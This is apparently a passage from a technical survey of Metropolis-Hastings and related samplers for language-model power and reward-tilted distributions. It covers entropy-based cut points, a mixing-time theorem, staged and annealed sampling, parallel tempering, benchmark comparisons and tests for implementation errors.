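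Entropy cuts fall at decision points about three times as often as uniform cuts, but most still fall elsewhere. On MATH500, 19.6% of entropy cuts were at decision points, compared with 5.6% of uniform cuts. On HumanEval the figures were 29.0% and 9.3%. Entropy cuts with larger jumps were more likely to be at decision points. In the quarter with the largest jumps, 33.6% were at decision points on MATH500 and 50.6% on HumanEval, compared with 10.1% and 11.8% in the quarter with the smallest. These are the most direct measurements of what the rule does, although they rely on one model's judgement.

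### A theorem for trees of decisions

Zhou and colleagues compare the two cut rules in the stylised tree described earlier, where stretches of forced tokens separate a few real choices. Every text has T tokens and k such choices, or decisions, and the first b tokens settle the first one. The theorem assumes a chain that works on complete texts from the start, and four conditions:

- The target π gives every text nearly the same probability, within a factor of e^η of an equal share.
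- After any prefix, the proposal g gives every possible suffix at least e^(−η) times an equal share.
- The entropy jump has the same positive value at every decision and is zero everywhere else.
- The options at a decision lead to subtrees of the same shape.

With η = 0, both distributions are exactly uniform over the texts in the tree. The theorem measures the distance between the chain's distribution and the target by total variation, the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of texts. To bring this distance below ε, the entropy-cut chain needs at most about

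e^(2η) · k · log(1/ε)

steps. If the first decision comes in the first half of the text, the uniform-cut chain needs at least a constant times T/b steps, where the constant depends on ε.

The proof of the upper bound starts from the last condition. Because the subtrees have the same shape, every text has its decisions at the same k depths. The jumps at those depths are equal, so the program chooses each decision with probability 1/k. The total weight is also the same for every text, so the correction W(y)/W(y′) is always 1.

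Now consider a step that cuts at the first decision. Everything before it is forced, so the proposal can produce any text y′. The first two conditions together imply that g(y′) is at least e^(−2η) · π(y′). The chance that the chain proposes y′ and accepts it is

g(y′) · min{1, [π(y′) · g(y)] / [π(y) · g(y′)]} = min{g(y′), π(y′) · g(y)/π(y)}

Both terms on the right are at least e^(−2η) · π(y′). A cut at the first decision can therefore be treated as replacing the current text with an independent draw from the target with probability at least e^(−2η). The program cuts there once in k steps on average, so each step makes such a draw with probability at least e^(−2η)/k. After t steps, the chance that no such draw has occurred is at most exp(−t · e^(−2η)/k), which also bounds the distance from the target. Setting this bound equal to ε and solving for t gives the theorem's number of steps.

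For the lower bound, suppose the uniform-cut chain starts from a text whose first decision takes an option with target probability at most 1/2. The chain keeps that option until a cut falls early enough to change it, which happens with probability b/T per step. After t steps, it still has the option with probability at least (1 − b/T)^t. The distance from the target is at least this probability minus 1/2, so it stays large until t is of order T/b.

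For example, with T = 1,000, k = 8, b = 5 and η = 0, entropy cuts need at most 12 steps to bring the distance down to 1/4, while uniform cuts need at least 58.

### Why the theorem does not show that keeping a prefix helps

The proof of the upper bound uses only the cuts at the first decision, not those at the other k − 1 decisions, which keep part of the text. If every step cut at the first decision and so resampled the whole response, the same argument would give a mixing time of e^(2η) · log(1/ε), without the factor k. At η = 0, a single resample of the whole response is an exact draw from the target.

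Under the theorem's conditions, the mixing time of any cut rule depends mainly on how often it cuts early enough to resample the first decision. The table below compares four rules for the example above, assuming for the entropy rule that the decisions are evenly spaced.

| Cut rule | Chance per step of reopening the first decision | Average steps until it does | Tokens generated by then |
|---|---|---|---|
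| Uniform | 0.005 | 200 | 100,000 |
| Entropy jumps | 0.125 | 8 | 4,500 |
| 10% complete rewrites, otherwise uniform | 0.105 | 9.6 | 5,300 |
| Complete rewrite every time | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

Entropy cuts are far better than uniform cuts, but a 10% share of complete rewrites does almost as well without using any entropies. With more than about ten decisions it would reopen the first one more often than entropy cuts do. Resampling the whole response is best by either measure. (The table and the comparison are worked out here from the theorem's conditions.)

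The conditions favour complete rewrites because they make the proposal close to the target, whereas suffix resampling is useful when the two are far apart. The proof also covers that case if e^(2η) is replaced with the largest value of π(y)/g(y), but the bound is then very weak. In the earlier example with two blocks of text, the model writes a good version of both blocks with probability 0.0001. The largest ratio is therefore about 10,000, and with two decisions the bound is about 20,000 · log(1/ε) steps. This agrees with the 20,000 steps that the chain needed to switch between good openings. The bound does not reflect the advantage of keeping a prefix, which let the chain find its first good text in 400 steps by building on a partial success.

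Real solutions also seem to contain more decisions than the theorem's comparison suggests. If 5.6% of uniform cuts on MATH500 fall at decision points, a 1,000-token solution has about 56 of them. At η = 0 and ε = 1/4, the upper bound for entropy cuts is then 78 steps, while the lower bound for uniform cuts is about 288/b. Entropy cuts are provably faster only if the first decision comes within the first three tokens. They may well be faster in other cases, but the theorem does not prove this.

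Jumps in real text vary in size and number, so the condition of equal jumps does not hold. The total weight then differs from text to text, and the correction lowers some acceptance probabilities, as in the example where the probability was 0.06. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether entropy cuts help in practice.

### Accuracy on reasoning problems

Zhou and colleagues compared entropy cuts with uniform cuts on five small and medium-sized open models. Both samplers lengthened the text in 16 stages, with ten Metropolis-Hastings steps in each. The benchmarks were MATH500, HumanEval, GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and AIME26 (30 competition problems from 2026). The target was the power distribution with α = 5 on HumanEval and α = 4 on the other benchmarks.

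Entropy cuts had the higher average accuracy in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, but the gain varied greatly. On MATH500 it was 5.9 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B (from 73.1% to 79.0%), 4.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.1 for Phi-4-mini-instruct. The median gain across all 20 combinations was 0.9 points. For comparison, moving from ordinary to low-temperature sampling raised the MATH500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 35.9% to 62.3%.

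For two of the models and three of the benchmarks, they tested whether the difference between the cut rules could be due to chance. The test compares the samplers question by question and accounts for the tendency of repeated runs on the same question to give similar results.

| Model | Benchmark | Uniform cuts | Entropy cuts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 72.1% | 78.3% | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
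| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 60.3% | 58.7% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME26 | 9.5% | 13.1% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH500 | 79.5% | 80.2% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | HumanEval | 75.8% | 79.3% | 0.003 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME26 | 8.4% | 8.7% | 0.75 |

Entropy cuts were significantly better in two of the six settings and scored lower in one, though not significantly. Both significant results would remain significant after correcting for six comparisons. Some scores differ from those in the main comparison because the test uses separate paired runs. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on HumanEval, entropy cuts scored lower in this test but higher in the main comparison (59.9% to 59.8%), so it is probably best to treat the two rules as equal there. AIME26 has only 30 problems, so even a difference of 3.6 points is weak evidence.

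The exponent κ seems to matter little once it is large enough. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, accuracy was similar for all values from 2 upwards. After the same number of steps in this setting, entropy cuts produced solutions with a higher probability under the base model than uniform cuts did. This suggests that entropy cuts move the chain towards the power distribution faster but, like QUEST's rising rewards, does not show that the chain has mixed.

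### Best-of-N with the same number of tokens

A chain uses many more tokens than a single answer, so Zhou and colleagues also compared it with best-of-N sampling, which generates several independent answers and keeps one. For each question, they counted every token the entropy-cut chain generated, including those in rejected proposals. They drew independent answers until these totaled at least as many tokens, and kept the answer with the highest average log probability per token under the base model.

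With ordinary samples, best-of-N scored lower than entropy cuts in all six settings. The difference was significant on MATH500 and HumanEval for both models. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 75.7% on MATH500 with best-of-N and 78.8% with entropy cuts. With low-temperature samples, best-of-N scored significantly lower in five settings, but it scored higher for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on HumanEval, at 61.0% against 58.9%.

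These results make it unlikely that the chain's advantage comes only from generating more text. However, average log probability is a poor way to choose an answer. Compared with taking a single low-temperature sample, using it to choose among several lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's accuracy from 77.6% to 74.4% on MATH500 and from 6.2% to 3.1% on AIME26. For the mathematics problems, a majority vote over the same samples would be a more demanding comparison, and it also needs no outside score.

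Best-of-N also does not sample from the power distribution. A direct test of whether keeping a prefix helps would compare it with resampling the whole response, using the same target, proposals and number of tokens. Zhou and colleagues did not run this test, so neither their theorem nor their experiments settle the question.

### Time per step and later variants

Zhou and colleagues say that computing the cut weights adds no overhead because the model already produces the necessary probabilities when it evaluates a text. A step can still take longer, according to timings in *PreSTO*. With Qwen3.5-9B on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, a step took 7.6 seconds with entropy cuts and 5.0 with uniform cuts. On LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, it took 4.6 seconds with entropy cuts and 5.4 with uniform cuts. Suffixes get longer when a rule moves cuts towards the start of a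 text and shorter when it moves them towards the end, which may explain why the difference goes both ways. Comparing cut rules by the number of steps alone could therefore overstate or understate the benefit of entropy cuts.

In the same experiments, proposals for the Qwen models had a nearly certain outcome (an acceptance probability below 1% or above 99%) 56% to 95% of the time with uniform cuts and 60% to 92% of the time with entropy cuts, depending on the model and benchmark. Entropy cuts did not make nearly certain outcomes noticeably less common. These figures combine acceptances and rejections, so they do not show which rule moves the chain more often.

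Guo and colleagues, who measured the long predictable stretches in reasoning traces, also choose cuts by token entropy. *PreSTO* tested a variant of their sampler that draws several candidate suffixes at each step and chooses among them with an acceptance rule designed for multiple candidates. This gives the chain more than one chance to move at each cut but multiplies the tokens generated per step. Another 2026 method, *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling* by Meng, Xie and Chen, adds terms to the target, according to *PreSTO*. Any resulting gain in accuracy would not be evidence for a particular cut rule, because it could come from a better target as well as from faster mixing.

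## Building up the text or the target in stages

A chain on a long text rarely proposes a new opening, and it rejects most of those it does propose. Two methods let the opening change early in the run, when changes are easier. The first starts the chain on a short text, where every cut is close to the beginning, and lengthens the text in stages. The second starts with a target distribution close to the base model's own, under which the chain accepts most rewrites, and sharpens the target in stages.

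### Growing the text one block at a time

Karan and Du use the first remedy in their sampler for the power distribution. They allow up to 3,072 tokens, in 16 blocks of 192, and set α = 4 with suffixes generated at temperature 1/4. The sampler works as follows:

1. Generate 192 tokens.
2. Run ten suffix-resampling steps on them. Each step draws a cut point uniformly, regenerates the text up to token 192, and accepts or rejects the result. The target in this stage is p(first 192 tokens)^α.
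3. Generate another 192 tokens after the current text.
4. Run ten steps on all 384 tokens, with p(first 384 tokens)^α as the target. A cut can fall in either block.
5. Keep adding blocks until the text ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

Karan and Du use stages because a chain on long sequences can take exponentially many steps to converge from a bad starting point. Each stage gives the next a reasonable start, so the next stage's ten steps mainly have to correct the newest block.

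The acceptance ratio in their printed algorithm mistakenly uses the previous stage's target, which ignores the newest block. The accompanying text makes clear that the chain should sample from the current stage's target, and the version that Zhou and colleagues print does this.

### What the stages do for the opening

If the text fills all 3,072 tokens, the sampler takes 160 steps. In stage k the text has 192k tokens, so a step cuts within the first ten tokens with probability 10/(192k). The expected number of such cuts over all stages is

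10 · (10/192) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16) = 1.76

The table compares this with 160 steps on a text that has its full length from the start. (The figures are worked out here from Karan and Du's settings.)

| | 16 stages of 10 steps | 160 steps at full length |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cuts in the first ten tokens | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance of no such cut | 17% | 59% |
| Chance of at least one complete rewrite | 16% | 5% |
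| Tokens generated in proposals | 131,000 | 246,000 |

The first stage contributes 0.52 cuts, the same number as all 160 steps at full length, and generates fewer than 1,000 tokens. The sixteenth stage adds only 0.03 cuts.

The chain is also more likely to accept a new opening in the early stages, because a complete rewrite replaces only a short text. In the additive model, with the variation of 0.3 per token assumed earlier for the power distribution, a chain at equilibrium accepts 0.3% of complete rewrites at 192 tokens and practically none at 3,072. During ten steps on a fresh draft, the chain is still far from equilibrium, so the actual rate in the first stage should be higher.

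Typical answers benefit less than the table suggests. The sampler's answers to MATH500 problems averaged 679 tokens. A text of that length goes through four stages, with an average of 1.1 cuts falling in its first ten tokens, compared with 0.6 if all 40 steps were run at full length.

### Only the last stage aims at the final target

Under the power distribution, the probability of an opening is proportional to p(opening)^α times the sum of p(continuation | opening)^α over all possible continuations. The early stages leave out that sum, so they favour openings that are likely on their own, whether or not they lead to likely complete texts.

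In the earlier example with α = 2, the first token is A with probability 0.4 or B with probability 0.6, and B leads to three equally likely endings while A leads to one. Suppose the text is 3,072 tokens long, the three endings diverge only in the last block, and all remaining tokens are forced. The target distributions of the first 15 stages then give A a probability of 31%, as low-temperature sampling does. The last stage's target gives A the correct 57%, but only a complete rewrite can change the first token, and the chance that ten steps include one is 0.3%. The output therefore starts with A about 31% of the time. The chain would need about 6,000 steps at full length to close two thirds of the gap.

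Karan and Du therefore call their algorithm approximate. Someone who needs accurate frequencies could start from the staged text and run a much longer chain on full-length texts.

Growing a text in stages also requires a target for unfinished texts. The power distribution provides one because the base model assigns a probability to every opening. Since a translation metric provides no such target, growing a text towards the reward-tilted distribution would require estimating V, the average of exp(r(y)/β) over all completions, and suffix resampling was meant to avoid that estimate.

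### Answers that end before the limit

Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues found an error in how Karan and Du's implementation handles answers that end early (*Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, 2026). The implementation regenerates a suffix only up to the current length of the text. If it accepts a suffix that ends sooner, no later proposal in that stage can make the text longer. The correct rule would reject such a move, because the reverse move has probability zero. The implementation can accept the move because it compares the scores of the two texts only up to the end of the shorter one.

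They illustrate this with a model that writes "a" or the end token, each with probability 1/2, up to a limit of two tokens. At α = 2, the text that ends immediately should appear two thirds of the time. The faulty sampler gets trapped on one-token texts and eventually spends half its time on a single "a", an unfinished text with zero probability under the target.

The fix is to let every proposal run up to the full length of the stage and pad texts that end sooner, as described earlier for the length correction. In the example, each step then reduces the distance from the target by a factor of 5/8.

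It is unclear how much this error affected Karan and Du's results. Their sampler's answers to MATH500 problems averaged 679 tokens, against 600 for the base model's, so the error did not shorten answers drastically. A correct sampler might still have produced longer ones.

### Accuracy compared with reinforcement learning

Karan and Du compared their sampler with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method that rewards a model for answers that do better than others it gave to the same question. They trained each model on problems from MATH, the collection that MATH500 comes from. The table gives the percentage of single answers that were correct.

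| Model | Benchmark | Low temperature | Staged sampler | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA Diamond | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA Diamond | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
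| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | HumanEval | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | GPQA Diamond | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

The staged sampler beat low-temperature sampling in all nine cases, by 1.5 to 14.7 points. It beat GRPO in five, including all three on HumanEval, which tests programming rather than the mathematics the models had trained on. Its 60-point lead over GRPO with Phi-3.5 is mainly due to a bad training run, since the untrained model had solved 21.3%.

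HumanEval scores also depend heavily on the set-up. With ordinary sampling, Qwen2.5-7B solved 32.9% of the problems in Karan and Du's test and 64.0% in *Power-SMC*. Power sampling raised the score by 29 points in the first test but only 12 in the second.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model grades replies to general requests, the staged sampler beat GRPO for all three models, but for Phi-3.5, low-temperature sampling scored slightly higher than either. The advantage on mathematics is not universal. The AIME experiment in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* found little or no gain. It also used 16 blocks and ten steps per block, but its limit of 8,192 tokens made each block 512 tokens long, so the same number of steps had to correct much more new text.

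GRPO tends to make a model's answers more alike. In Karan and Du's tests with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the staged sampler had a higher pass@k than GRPO on MATH500 for every k above 1, and it matched the base model at large k. GRPO's answers also clustered at the highest probabilities under the base model, while the sampler's were more spread out. Both results concern variety across separate runs.

Karan and Du also varied the number of steps per stage. Accuracy rose by three to four points between zero and two steps, rose by at most another three to four between two and ten, and stayed roughly level after that. This levelling off is a sensible reason to stop at ten if accuracy is the goal, but it does not show that the chain has reached the power distribution. Ten more steps on a 679-token text would cut within the first ten tokens only 0.15 times on average, so the opening would hardly change even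 if it were wrong.

### The number of tokens

Karan and Du estimate that generating T tokens in blocks of B, with N steps per stage, requires about N·T²/(4B) proposal tokens. With N = 10, B = 192 and T = 679, this is 8.84 times the length of the answer, which is the factor of nine given earlier. The formula omits a term that is small for long texts but substantial here. Ten steps at each of the lengths 192, 384, 576 and 679 generate about 9,200 tokens, or 13.5 times the length of the answer. Because the number of tokens grows with the square of the length, a few long answers raise the average further.

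They conclude from their estimate that sampling takes roughly as much generation as one pass of GRPO training over a dataset of the same size, with eight answers per question. However, the sampler repeats this work for every new question, while training happens once.

Larger blocks reduce the number of stages but leave more new text to correct in each. According to Guo and colleagues, a 2025 method by Abdulloh uses smaller blocks where the model is uncertain. The sampler by Guo and colleagues skips the resampling steps for predictable blocks and otherwise cuts within the current block. This saves tokens, but if no cut can fall in an earlier block, the first block can no longer change once the second begins.

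### Sequential Monte Carlo and lookahead sampling

Other methods target the power distribution without a Markov chain. *Power-SMC* uses sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many candidate texts in parallel. It generates each token of a candidate at temperature 1/α and multiplies that candidate's weight by Z, the same sum over the vocabulary that determines acceptance in a chain.

The program copies candidates with high weights and drops those with low ones when the effective sample size, 1/(W₁² + … + W_N²), falls below a threshold. Here the weights W add up to 1. For example, four candidates with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective sample size of 1.9. At the end, the program draws one candidate in proportion to its weight.

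The intermediate targets are the same as in staged growth with one-token blocks, so the program can drop an opening that would have led to a good text. Unlike a suffix chain, it can't go back and write a new opening. *Power-SMC* therefore offers a schedule that starts at α = 1 and raises α over the first part of the text. The method adjusts the weights at each increase, so the final target stays the same.

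Scalable Power Sampling, a 2026 method by Ji and colleagues, instead accounts for what could follow each candidate token. The power distribution's probability for a next token v is proportional to p(v | tokens so far)^α times the sum of p(continuation)^α over all continuations of v. In the example with A and B, that sum is 1 after A and 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3 after B. Multiplying the low-temperature weights of 0.16 and 0.36 by these sums gives 0.16 and 0.12, so A gets the correct probability of 57%. For real text, the method estimates the sum from a few trial continuations of each candidate token.

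Zhou and colleagues compared these methods with staged Metropolis-Hastings on five models. They implemented the other two methods themselves, using 64 candidates for sequential Monte Carlo and eight candidates with eight continuations each for lookahead. The table shows their results in per cent, averaged over the five models.

| Benchmark | Low temperature | Uniform-cut chain | Sequential Monte Carlo | Lookahead |
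|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 63.9 | 67.6 | 69.2 | 68.7 |
| HumanEval | 64.3 | 67.0 | 65.7 | 64.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 33.0 | 32.9 | 32.4 | 32.4 |
| AIME26 | 5.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

No method is consistently best. The chain scored higher than sequential Monte Carlo in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and higher than lookahead in 9. On GPQA Diamond, none of the three improved on low-temperature sampling.

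*Power-SMC* reports that its method matched or beat the chain in 13 of 16 combinations, but mostly by small margins. For the two Qwen2.5 models, the MATH500 accuracies it lists for the chain are identical to those Karan and Du published, so they may not come from new runs.

The two papers disagree much more about speed. In *Power-SMC*'s test with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, the chain took 28 times as long as ordinary generation, and sequential Monte Carlo took 1.6 times as long. Zhou and colleagues found similar running times for the chain and sequential Monte Carlo, while lookahead took nearly twice as long.

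The software may explain much of this. *Power-SMC* used a standard library without a specialised inference engine, while Zhou and colleagues used vLLM, an engine designed to serve many requests at once. A chain must run its steps in sequence, which leaves the processor underused if there is only one question to answer. Sequential Monte Carlo uses the spare capacity to run candidates in parallel, but generating 64 candidates takes about 64 times as many tokens as generating a single answer. When there are many questions to process together, the chain's lower token count matters more than the delay from running its steps in sequence.

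### Tightening the target

The second remedy keeps the text at full length and changes β or α. It suits the reward-tilted distribution because the program scores only finished texts.

In the additive model with 100-token texts and σ/β = 0.4, a chain at equilibrium accepts 0.5% of complete rewrites. With β ten times as large, it accepts 78%. If it spends equal time at ten evenly spaced values of 1/β, it accepts 23% of complete rewrites overall, about 50 times the share at full strength. (These figures are worked out here.)

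Dorman and colleagues used this approach, called annealing, in their study of TinyStories-8M, the small model trained on children's stories. They tilted its distribution towards texts that are hard to read and then, in separate chains, towards easy ones. In each direction, the chains ran for 40,000 steps at each of ten increasing strengths, and the last text at one strength became the first at the next. They repeated the procedure for a second score, the log probability of the text.

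Their totals imply ten parallel chains in each direction, which accounts for the eight million steps per score mentioned earlier and, at about 50 tokens per step, the 400 million tokens. They discarded the first 10% of the steps at each strength, and dropped every strength at which the parallel chains disagreed too much according to the Gelman-Rubin statistic. About seven million samples remained, including 200,000 ordinary ones they had added.

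Annealing suited this study because samples at every strength were useful for estimating probabilities. Someone who wants only the strongest target can discard the samples from weaker ones. But a chain has to go through the strengths in order, and its samples at neighbouring strengths are correlated. Dorman and colleagues suggest moving to the next strength only once the parallel chains agree, rather than after a fixed number of steps.

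The opening of the final text may still reflect an earlier, weaker target. Suppose the base model chooses between two openings with equal probability. The first always leads to a score of 0.5, while the second leads to a score of 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise to 0. The target gives the first opening 61% of the probability at 1/β = 3, but only 6% at 1/β = 10. If the opening stops changing near 1/β = 3, most chains keep the first one to the end. Slower annealing would help, as would more frequent complete rewrites at higher values of 1/β.

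Annealing did not keep the strongly tilted chains from getting stuck. When the tilt favoured hard-to-read text, these chains often ended up in highly repetitive texts, such as one that repeats the syllable "ru" more than 50 times. The model gives such texts a fairly high probability, and their long invented words give them an extreme score. Dorman and colleagues did not compare annealed chains with chains run at a constant strength, so their results don't show how much annealing helped.

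### Exchanging texts between chains

Annealing passes texts only from weak targets to strong ones. Parallel tempering, also called replica exchange, runs chains at several target strengths at once and lets them swap texts. A chain stuck on one text can then get a different one from a chain that moves more freely.

If chains at β₁ and β₂ hold texts with scores r₁ and r₂, they accept a swap with probability

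min{1, exp((1/β₁ − 1/β₂) · (r₂ − r₁))}

The base model's probabilities cancel because each text appears once under each target. For example, a chain at β = 0.1 holds a translation that scores 0.80, and a chain at β = 0.2 holds one with a different opening that scores 0.70. They swap with probability exp(5 × (−0.10)) = 0.61. A swap gives the first chain a new opening and an ending that already suits it, which a single complete rewrite would be very unlikely to produce.

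Dorman and colleagues proposed this as an extension but did not test it. Theodoropoulos and colleagues have since tried it on text with a method called Parallel Power Tempering. Each chain has its own power α, and all chains extend their texts block by block to the same length. After the resampling steps in each stage, neighbouring chains propose swapping texts, starting with the two lowest powers, so a good text can move up several levels in one pass. The output comes from the chain with the target power. Theodoropoulos and colleagues cite an earlier 2026 method by He and colleagues that exchanges texts between chains with different prefix lengths.

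For chains with powers α₁ < α₂ and texts y₁ and y₂, the swap probability is

min{1, exp((α₂ − α₁) · (log p(y₁) − log p(y₂)))}

The program already has both log probabilities, so a swap needs no more model calls. Running the chains takes most of the computation. Neighbouring powers must be close enough for swaps to succeed, and Theodoropoulos and colleagues recommend spacing them so that swaps succeed equally often for every pair.

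A rough calculation gives an idea of how many chains this takes. If the log probabilities of the texts at each power are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 10 nats, powers 0.17 apart accept about 23% of swaps, and powers 1 apart almost none. Going from α = 1 to α = 4 would then take about 19 chains. In practice the spread should shrink as α grows, which would allow wider gaps at the top. (The estimate is worked out here in the same way as the additive model.)

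Theodoropoulos and colleagues report that the method substantially improves on a single chain and beats models trained with reinforcement learning in nearly all of their tests, which cover mathematics, science and programming. The gain over a single chain could come from the swaps between chains, the larger number of chains, or the correction of the error with early endings. A comparison with the same number of corrected chains without swaps would show how much the swaps contribute.

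## Checking the chain and using its samples

A chain with the wrong acceptance rule or a frozen opening can still produce fluent, high-scoring text, so good output does not show that the sampler is correct. Checks should start with programming errors, on a problem small enough to enumerate, and only then turn to whether the chain has run long enough.

### A test on four texts

Suppose every text has two tokens, each 0 or 1, with no end token, and the base model gives each of the four texts a probability of 1/4. The reward gives the text 11 three times the weight of each of the others. The target distribution therefore gives 11 a probability of 1/2 and each of 00, 01 and 10 a probability of 1/6. The program cuts at c = 0 or c = 1 with equal probability.

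From 11, a cut at 0 proposes each of the four texts with probability 1/4, and a cut at 1 proposes 10 or 11 with probability 1/2 each. The probability of proposing 10 is 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/8, and the probability is 1/8 each for 00 and 01. The chain accepts a move away from 11 with probability 1/3 and accepts every other proposal. This gives the following transition probabilities.

| From | to 00 | to 01 | to 10 | to 11 |
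|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 01 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 10 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| 11 | 1/24 | 1/24 | 1/8 | 19/24 |

When the chain follows the target distribution, it moves from 11 to 10 at a rate of 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16, and from 10 to 11 at a rate of 1/6 × 3/8 = 1/16. It moves between 11 and 00, and between 11 and 01, at a rate of 1/48 in each direction. The other three texts have equal target probabilities, and the transition probabilities between any two of them are the same in both directions, so detailed balance holds for every pair.

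The test should use the real sampling code and replace only the model and the score. In a single chain of 100,000 steps, the share of 11 should be within about 0.01 of 1/2. (Successive steps are correlated, so the chain is worth about 23,000 independent draws.)

This test would miss some errors. With a uniform base model and texts of equal length, the suffix ratio is always 1, so a program for the pure score target could omit it without changing the result. A second run can detect this error if the model writes 1 with probability 0.8 at each position and all four texts have the same score. The correct share of 11 is then 1/4, but a program without the suffix ratio gives 0.64.

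A test can find length errors only if its texts differ in length. The earlier example with an empty answer and "Yes" detects an omitted length correction. The example from Theodoropoulos and colleagues, where the model writes "a" or ends the text, detects the error with answers that stop early.

### Counting rejected steps

If implemented exactly as printed, Faria and colleagues' algorithm would omit the repeats after rejected steps. The four-text example shows how much this matters.

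If the program records only accepted proposals, the rate at which y enters the record is the rate of accepted moves into y, including accepted copies of y itself. By detailed balance, this equals the rate of accepted moves out of y, so the program samples

π(y) · a(y)

up to a constant, where a(y) is the average acceptance probability of proposals made from y. From 11, the chain proposes 11 again with probability 3/8 and another text with probability 5/8, so a(11) = 3/8 + 5/8 × 1/3 = 7/12. For the other texts a(y) = 1. The text 11 gets a weight of 1/2 × 7/12 = 7/24, and each of the others gets 4/24. The recorded share of 11 is therefore 7/19, or 0.37, instead of 1/2.

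If the program also leaves out accepted proposals that reproduce the current text, each of the four texts makes up 1/4 of the record. The record then looks exactly like ordinary samples from the base model, even though the chain itself is correct.

On real text, omitting repeats works against the purpose of the sampler. The chain usually rejects more proposals from texts with high rewards, so these texts lose the most repeats. If two texts are equally likely under the target but the chain accepts 20% of proposals from one and 80% from the other, a record without repeats contains the second four times as often. If the QUEST experiments had omitted repeats, their averages would probably have understated the quality of the target distribution.

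The quick-start example for the QUEST package on PyPI runs a chain for ten steps and prints a list of samples. The example does not show whether the list repeats a text after a rejection. A user can check by running the chain with a small β, which makes it reject most proposals, and comparing the number of samples for one prompt with the number of steps.

Faria and Smith's description of QAlign, which adapts QUEST to reward models trained on preference data, is similarly ambiguous. They state the repeat rule correctly, and their formula for choosing an answer sums over every step, but they also write that the procedure returns "the set of accepted samples".

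### Checking that the first token can change

In the four-text test, a program that cuts only at c = 1 never changes the first token. If the chain starts with a 1, the share of 11 is 3/4, and if it starts with a 0, the share is 0. The average over many chains with random starts is 0.375, almost the same as the 0.37 from recording only accepted proposals, so it is better to look at single chains than at an average over many.

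The procedure that Dorman and colleagues print for their TinyStories study has this restriction, as they note. The mistake is easy to make because an index can mark either the last token to keep or the first one to replace. In their main text it marks the first token to replace, and in their appendix it marks the last token to keep. The appendix runs the index from 1 to the length of the text, so the first token always stays, and one step in 100 replaces nothing.

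They also applied the method to four other prompts. The restriction would have mattered more for these prompts if the first new token was less predictable than the one after "rhinoc".

The program can log its cut points to check for this error. With uniform cuts, the smallest should be 0 and the largest n − 1, and 0 should appear about once every n steps.

### Comparing several chains

Once the code passes these tests, the question is whether a chain on real text has run for long enough. The usual approach is to run several chains from independent drafts and see whether they agree. The Gelman-Rubin statistic measures this for any number the program can compute from a text, such as its reward. With chains of L steps each, it is

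GR = (L − 1)/L + V/W

where V is the variance of the chain averages and W is the average variance within a chain. If the chains agree, V is small and the statistic is close to 1. Many programs report the square root of this expression, while Dorman and colleagues print it without the root. They kept only tilts with a value below 1.1.

A threshold of 1.1 is not very strict. The average of N independent draws has a variance of W/N, so a value of 1.1 without the root means that each chain is equivalent to about ten independent draws. With the root, the same threshold allows chains equivalent to only about five. The TinyStories chains kept 36,000 steps at each strength, but a tilt that only just passed would have provided about 100 independent draws from ten chains. For 100 draws per chain, the value without the root has to be about 1.01.

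Dorman and colleagues computed the statistic only for the score they were studying. Suppose half of the chains always begin with "The" and the other half with "A", but both groups have the same distribution of scores. The statistic for the score is then close to 1, although no chain has changed its first token. A program should also compute the statistic for other properties, such as the length, the final answer, or an indicator that is 1 if the text begins with "The" and 0 otherwise. In this example the indicator never varies within a chain, so W is zero and the statistic is infinite.

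Chains can also agree because they all miss the same texts. If the base model uses a certain opening 1% of the time but that opening has half the probability under the target, there is a 90% chance that none of ten independent drafts begins that way. It helps to start some chains from deliberately different texts, such as a human translation or an answer written under another prompt. A correct chain converges from any text with positive probability under the target. If the chain that starts from the human translation keeps its opening and the other chains never reach it, the chains have not mixed.

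### Discarding the early steps

The first texts in a chain reflect its starting point more than its target, so programs usually discard some of them as burn-in. Dorman and colleagues discarded the first 10% at each strength. QUEST's printed algorithm includes a burn-in setting, but QAlign's formula for the final answer counts every text, including the initial draft. Counting the early texts pulls the result towards the answers that the base model would give, although the effect should be small in a long chain.

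The right burn-in percentage depends on the chain. If the reward rises for 60 steps and then levels off, discarding the first 10% of steps is too little for a 128-step chain but enough for a 1,024-step chain. A noticeable difference between estimates from the first half of the remaining steps and estimates from all of them is a reason to run the chain for longer. Burn-in does not help with an opening that never changes, because the later texts all share it.

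Good benchmark results are not evidence that a chain has converged. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) examines Markov chain and sequential Monte Carlo samplers for the power distribution and concludes that they fail to converge. It describes them as a search guided by likelihood, which can find good answers without producing them at the right frequencies.

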